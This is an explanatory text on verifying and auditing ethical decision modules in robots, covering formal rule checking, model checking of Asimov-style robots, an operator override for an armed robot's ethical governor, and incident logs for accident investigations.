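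Even with a good combination of model and code, someone still has to decide what a robot may do in a particular place. *ARC* argues that benchmark results need two further layers, one that certifies the whole system and one that records what a specific robot may do at a specific site. A hospital could then allow a robot to carry linen but not medicine, however well its model scored.

### Physical trials and conflicts that unfold over time

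RobotValues and the first ASIMOV benchmark test a model's answers without having a robot carry them out. A model can correctly choose to steady an elderly man but then move the robot's arm toward him too fast. Physical tests are much smaller because they are slow and sometimes dangerous. *LEASH* (2026) reports 3,312 simulated runs of a safety layer for robot planners but only 143 runs on a real tabletop arm, one for each task and setup. The researchers left GPT-6 Luna out of the physical tests because it had moved the arm unpredictably in preliminary trials. This was sensible, but it limits the physical results to models that had already seemed safe enough to test.

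The other large gap is that RobotValues doesn't test how conflicts develop over time. In each scene the robot chooses one action at one moment, and the benchmark doesn't record what happens next, such as someone slipping on the wet floor after the robot chooses to comfort the crying woman. A real conflict may also change while the robot acts. For example, a patient might refuse a tablet at eight, accept it at nine and ask the robot at ten not to tell her daughter.

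Small error rates add up within one long task, just as they do over many trips. Parada describes ER 2 as handling tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. If 200 of those decisions involve a value conflict and errors are independent, a model that respects the ranking 99 percent of the time has a 13 percent chance of completing the task without an error. A sequence can also go wrong when every choice in it looks right. Winfield's rescue robot kept changing course, but it would have received a perfect score on a benchmark that tests one action at a time.

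## Testing the ranking and explaining its decisions

Before the supply truck enters service, an officer has to accept or reject its value judgment module. A few successful deliveries are poor evidence, because the truck may not have met a value conflict on the way. The officer can learn more from five checks, in this order:

| Check | How the supply truck might fail it |
|---|---|
| Do the rules contradict one another? | One rule makes the truck stop for anyone who flags it down, another forbids stopping on bridges, and nobody has ranked them. |
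| Can every rule take effect? | The truck must give way to sirens but has no microphone. |
| Does the ranking hold for extreme inputs? | A long enough delay outweighs an injury. |
| Do small changes flip the choice? | Two extra minutes of predicted travel put the truck on a more exposed road. |
| Is there always an acceptable action? | A bridge closes behind the truck and the planner returns no plan. |

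The first two checks need only the written rules and a list of what the truck can detect. They are quick and best done before simulation, because there is little point in simulating a truck whose rules contradict one another.

### Searching for contradictions and dead rules

Software can find many of these faults if the rules are written in a formal language. SLEEC rules have a formal language that is close to English, as in "when the user asks for help dressing, start within 10 minutes, unless the curtains are open."

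*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) tests a tool called LEGOS-SLEEC, which translates normative rules into logical formulas. The tool then searches for a history, a timed list of events and robot actions, that fits a given description. For example, it can search for a history in which the robot breaks one rule but obeys all the others. If no such history exists, that rule is redundant.

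The researchers tried the tool on 233 rules for nine systems, including a dressing robot, a forest-protection drone and a driverless car. A later paper, *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), describes the same five kinds of fault.

| Fault | Meaning | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | triggering the rule always leads to a breach of some rule | 0 |
| Situational conflict | triggering the rule leads to an unavoidable breach in some situations | 20 |
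| Redundancy | removing the rule changes nothing | 8 |
| Restrictiveness | the rules prevent the system from doing its job | 2 |
| Insufficiency | the robot can obey every rule and still do something on a list of harms | 38 |

Each system took about 20 to 50 seconds on a laptop. The situational conflicts would have been hard to find by reading, because each involved two or three rules and depended on two or three of more than 20 facts about the surroundings. In one example, one rule requires a care robot to keep a fallen patient company, but another forbids this when the robot calls for support. The rules conflict only if the robot calls for support as the patient falls.

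Redundant rules do no harm at first, but they can puzzle an engineer who later changes one. In another example, the robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request. Two other rules require it to signal at once and to open them within 20 minutes of the signal. An engineer who relaxed the 30-minute limit to an hour would see no change in the robot's behavior, because the other two rules would still require it to open the curtains within about 20 minutes of the request.

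The teams had already reviewed their rules by hand, so the tool found faults that people had missed. But Feng and colleagues wrote both the tool and the test rules, although they kept the group that wrote the rules separate from the group that built the tool. They also did not compare the tool with a second human review. The search for insufficiency covers only harms that someone has listed. The participants dismissed six of its warnings as spurious and had to debate others, such as whether letting patients disconnect their health sensors was harmful.

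An older tool, SLEEC-TK, compares rules two at a time and checks their timing in detail. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) recommends using it alongside LEGOS-SLEEC, which checks the whole set of rules together. Suppose a two-handed robot must hold a patient's arm, carry a tray and keep one hand free. It can obey any two of these rules but not all three, so comparing them in pairs would miss the conflict.

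*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) advises repairing a set of rules by resolving vacuous conflicts first and redundancies last, because conflicts affect which rules are redundant.

In a ranked set of rules, a conflict is a defect only if the ranking doesn't settle it, so the officer should look up which rule prevails in each conflict the tool reports. A ranking can also leave a rule with no effect. A tester can check for this by deleting one rule at a time and rerunning the test cases. If deleting the exposure rule never changes the truck's route, either the cases are too easy or the higher-ranked rules already decide all of them.

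None of these searches can show that the rules are the ones people wanted. The medication robot's code mixed up moderate and low urgency, but a rule set with that mistake can still be consistent.

### Extreme inputs and small changes

A weighted sum can imitate a ranking only while its inputs stay within the range the designer expected. Suppose the truck minimizes

100 × people harmed + minutes late

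Suppose a self-driving delivery truck takes the route with the lowest penalty score, counting 100 points for an injury and one point for each minute of delay. The designer assumed that no delivery would be more than an hour late, so an injury would always outweigh a delay. Then a flood leaves only two routes. On the first, the truck would arrive 130 minutes late and harm nobody, which scores 130. On the second, it would arrive on time but injure a pedestrian, which scores 100, so the truck takes the second route. A tester can expose this fault by setting every lower-ranked measure to its largest possible value.

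A rulebook passes that test but may still mishandle missing data. If the camera stops working, the software may record "zero people" on a route instead of "unknown", which would make the route look safe. The tester should feed the module blank readings and impossible numbers to see whether it treats missing information as evidence of safety.

The tester looks for the smallest error that would change each choice. When lateness ranks above exposure, two extra minutes of predicted travel time make the truck switch from the gully to the road. If travel predictions are often wrong by that much, the choice between the two routes is partly luck. The commander may accept this because the difference in exposure is small, but should not accept an equally small error that sends the truck through the hospital.

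The same test works for perception. The tester replaces each object's label with the software's next best guess, such as "bush" instead of "person", and reruns the decision. If a single wrong label leads to a serious injury, the robot needs a second sensor or a more cautious rule for that case.

### Checking every state of a decision program

Tests like these cover only a sample of the possible inputs, but model checking covers all of them if the decision program is small enough. The model checker runs the program on one set of inputs, goes back to the last point where an input could have differed, and tries a different input there. It continues until it has examined every reachable state, meaning every combination of stored facts and next steps the program can reach. At each state, it checks whether a property that the designers have written in logic holds.

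The main property to verify for ETHAN, the agent that picks the least unethical plan, was that it broke a principle only if every other available plan was worse. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) reports a proof that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs." In the emergency landing, four sites that are each available or unavailable give 2⁴ = 16 combinations. A person could check those by hand, but 30 such yes-or-no facts would give more than a billion.

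The proof assumes that a planner outside the agent labels each plan with the right concerns. In the prototype, Dennis and colleagues wrote a stand-in for the planner for each scenario. If a real planner labeled a crowded field as empty, the aircraft would land among people even though the proof was still valid.

The ranking itself could also be wrong. If the designer entered the values in reverse order, the agent would still pass a test that only checks whether it follows the stored ranking. The tester therefore also needs to check some properties that don't refer to that ranking, such as "the aircraft never lands among people while an empty road is available."

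ETHAN's model checker, Agent Java PathFinder, can examine the code the agent will run, according to *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026). This is done before the mission, so it doesn't slow the robot down. The paper also suggests translating the proved properties into plain language, so that people without training in logic can check them against what they asked for.

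### From proof to a walking robot

Bremner and colleagues applied model checking to the humanoid robot that followed Asimov's laws. They put the ethical reasoning in a separate layer, between the software that proposes tasks and the software that moves the robot, so that they could verify that layer on its own.

About once a second, a simulator in this layer predicts the result of each proposed task. If every task would leave the human too close to danger, a planner adds three points where the robot could step into the human's path. A decision module compares the predicted results and picks an option, and a recorder logs the process.

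The researchers' earlier robots combined the dangers into a single score, which is hard to model-check because it can take a huge number of values. The new module only compares plans in pairs, on human danger, obedience and robot danger. On each criterion, one plan is better, the other is better, or they tie, so a pair of plans has 3³ = 27 possible combinations of results. Three plans form three pairs, which gives 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations before counting the module's other inputs.

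| Plans compared | States examined | Time for each property |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| Three | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

Bremner and colleagues proved one property for each of Asimov's laws. The robot never chooses a plan that is significantly more dangerous for the human than an available alternative. It chooses a plan that obeys an order less well than an alternative only if the alternative is worse for the human. It chooses a plan that is more dangerous for itself only if the alternative is worse for the human or obeys the order less well.

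The printed formulas don't all match these descriptions. The formula for the First Law reverses the two plans, and the one for the Third Law swaps the human's danger with the robot's. These are probably printing errors, because a correct program would fail the First Law formula as printed. But before accepting a proof, an officer should have someone check that the formula matches its description.

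A further property, that the robot always selects some plan, failed almost at once because the module selected nothing when the checker tried circular comparisons. The researchers then assumed that such circles could not occur. This assumption let them prove the property for three plans in about three days, and it made the other three-plan proofs possible. They had stopped an attempt without the assumption after a week. In their supplement, they argue informally that real-world distances cannot form such circles. They also suggest software that checks for broken assumptions while the robot is working.

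The check by Bremner and colleagues leaves two gaps. They consider three plans enough because the planner adds three, but in the rescue trials the robot chose among five: its two original destinations and the three new points. They also checked an automatic translation of the Python program, and they recommend a tool that would check Python directly.

The proof covers every input to the decision module but not physical movement, which the trials tested in only five situations. The simulator assumes that the human walks straight toward an object without knowing which objects are dangerous. Its estimates of the robot's walking time were also wrong, but the robot still reached the human in the rescue trials because it kept replanning.

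Model checking and rule analysis can both reveal that a robot has no acceptable action. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes such a case in a system that monitors a patient's vital signs. When the patient changes their consent during outdoor tracking, one rule forbids the tracking and another requires it to continue. The designers have to either add an action, such as telling the patient that monitoring will stop, or decide whether consent or monitoring takes priority. If no stable combination of rules and capabilities exists, *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* treats the project as infeasible, which for the officer means rejecting the module.

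### Overriding the module

A module that passes every check may still refuse an action that its operator thinks necessary, or permit one that seems wrong. Arkin and colleagues addressed this with a responsibility advisor for their armed robot. Before a mission, the advisor checks the operator's identity and training date. After the operator has accepted each obligation, it lists any prohibitions that have changed since the training, and the operator types their name to accept responsibility. The advisor also shows real incidents relevant to each rule.

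During the mission, the operator can reverse the ethical governor's decision in either direction:

| Governor | Operator | Result | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| forbids firing | no override | robot cannot fire | none |
| forbids firing | override | robot can fire | two people authorize it |
| permits firing | no override | robot can fire | none |
| permits firing | override | robot cannot fire | one operator, immediately |

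To release a forbidden weapon, the operator must check off each constraint the attack would break after reading an explanation of it. A second person, ideally the operator's immediate superior, must send a separate coded authorization. The system then logs the override and reports it to military lawyers and international authorities. Even when a human is in direct control, the robot warns of any violation and requires a second pull of the trigger.

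The argument for this override is that no list of rules foresees everything. Arkin and colleagues cite Michael Walzer, who accepts that a soldier or statesman may have to break the laws of war in the face of an "imminent catastrophe" and must then carry the guilt. But the override also lets an operator commit a war crime, and someone under fire may easily see a catastrophe where there is none. Arkin and colleagues advise against using it and say it may be wise to leave it out, so that the robot can err only by not firing. Leaving it out is the better design for a weapon, because lawyers receive the reports only after the operator has released it.

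An override that stops the robot is easier to defend. The operator may have noticed that the target is an ambulance, and a delay for explanations could kill someone. But holding fire can also kill if the robot was protecting soldiers, so once the stop has taken effect, the operator should see which obligation is going unmet. The supply truck cannot stop safely everywhere, so its stop button could send it to the nearest safe stopping place.

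The logic in the table is itself hazardous because Arkin and colleagues combine the two settings with an "exclusive or", so the override reverses whatever the governor has decided. Suppose the governor permits an attack and the operator uses the override to stop the robot. If a school bus then arrives and the governor switches to "forbid", the override will now permit the attack, unless it is turned off or something else intervenes. Separate "stop" and "permit" commands, with "stop" always prevailing, would remove this danger.

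Arkin and colleagues tested the advisor in two scenarios, with one experimenter playing an untrained user. The advisor displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. They left it to later experiments to find out whether such warnings change what operators do. Operators who see the same boxes before every mission may soon check them without reading.

### What an incident record must contain

After an accident, an investigator needs to know whether the robot misunderstood the scene or understood it and made a bad choice. The recorder in Bremner and colleagues' robot logs positions, the plans considered, each plan's scores, the information the software treated as true, and the rules it applied, all with timestamps. For the supply truck, the record should also contain the raw sensor data and any human commands.

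| Part of the record | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Raw sensor data beside the facts the software believed | It mistook a person for a bush. |
| Predicted violations beside what happened | It saw the person but predicted that they would stand still. |
| Every plan considered | The planner never proposed braking. |
| Rules, ranking and thresholds in force, with their version | The ranking put lateness above injury, or someone had changed it. |
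| The deciding comparison, and any override | The program departed from its ranking, or a person overruled it. |

The investigator can use this record to rerun the decision with the true facts. If the module chooses well, the fault was in its perception or prediction. If it makes the same bad choice, the fault was in the ranking, its measures or the list of plans. Both kinds of fault may be present, so the investigator should keep looking after finding a perception error.

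An investigation of Waymo's driverless taxis shows why the distinction matters. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened it in October 2025, after a video showed one of the taxis in Atlanta driving around a stopped school bus. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and children were getting off. Waymo said the bus was partly blocking a driveway the taxi was leaving, and that the lights and stop sign were not visible from there.

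If the taxi's log contained no flashing lights, its perception failed or its view was blocked, and better cameras would help. If the log contained the lights and the taxi drove on anyway, the ranking or the rule about school buses was wrong, which better cameras would not fix. The log might also list a stopped school bus with its lights "unknown". In that case the log was accurate, but the taxi treated unknown lights as off by default and needs a more cautious default.

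Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn argues in Iowa State University's announcement that a single blended score makes it hard to see why a robot chose as it did. With explicit priorities, a court can ask whether the robot followed the rules people had said mattered most. A robot that uses a weighted sum can also log each term, so an investigator could find the one that decided its choice. But a weight of 50 on traffic law doesn't show whether anyone meant to let the robot break the law to avoid a late delivery.

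The record is useful only to people who have access to it. Bremner and colleagues note that companies selling partly autonomous vehicles have let only their own experts examine the data. They argue that outsiders need access too, and that this need outweighs the companies' fear of liability.
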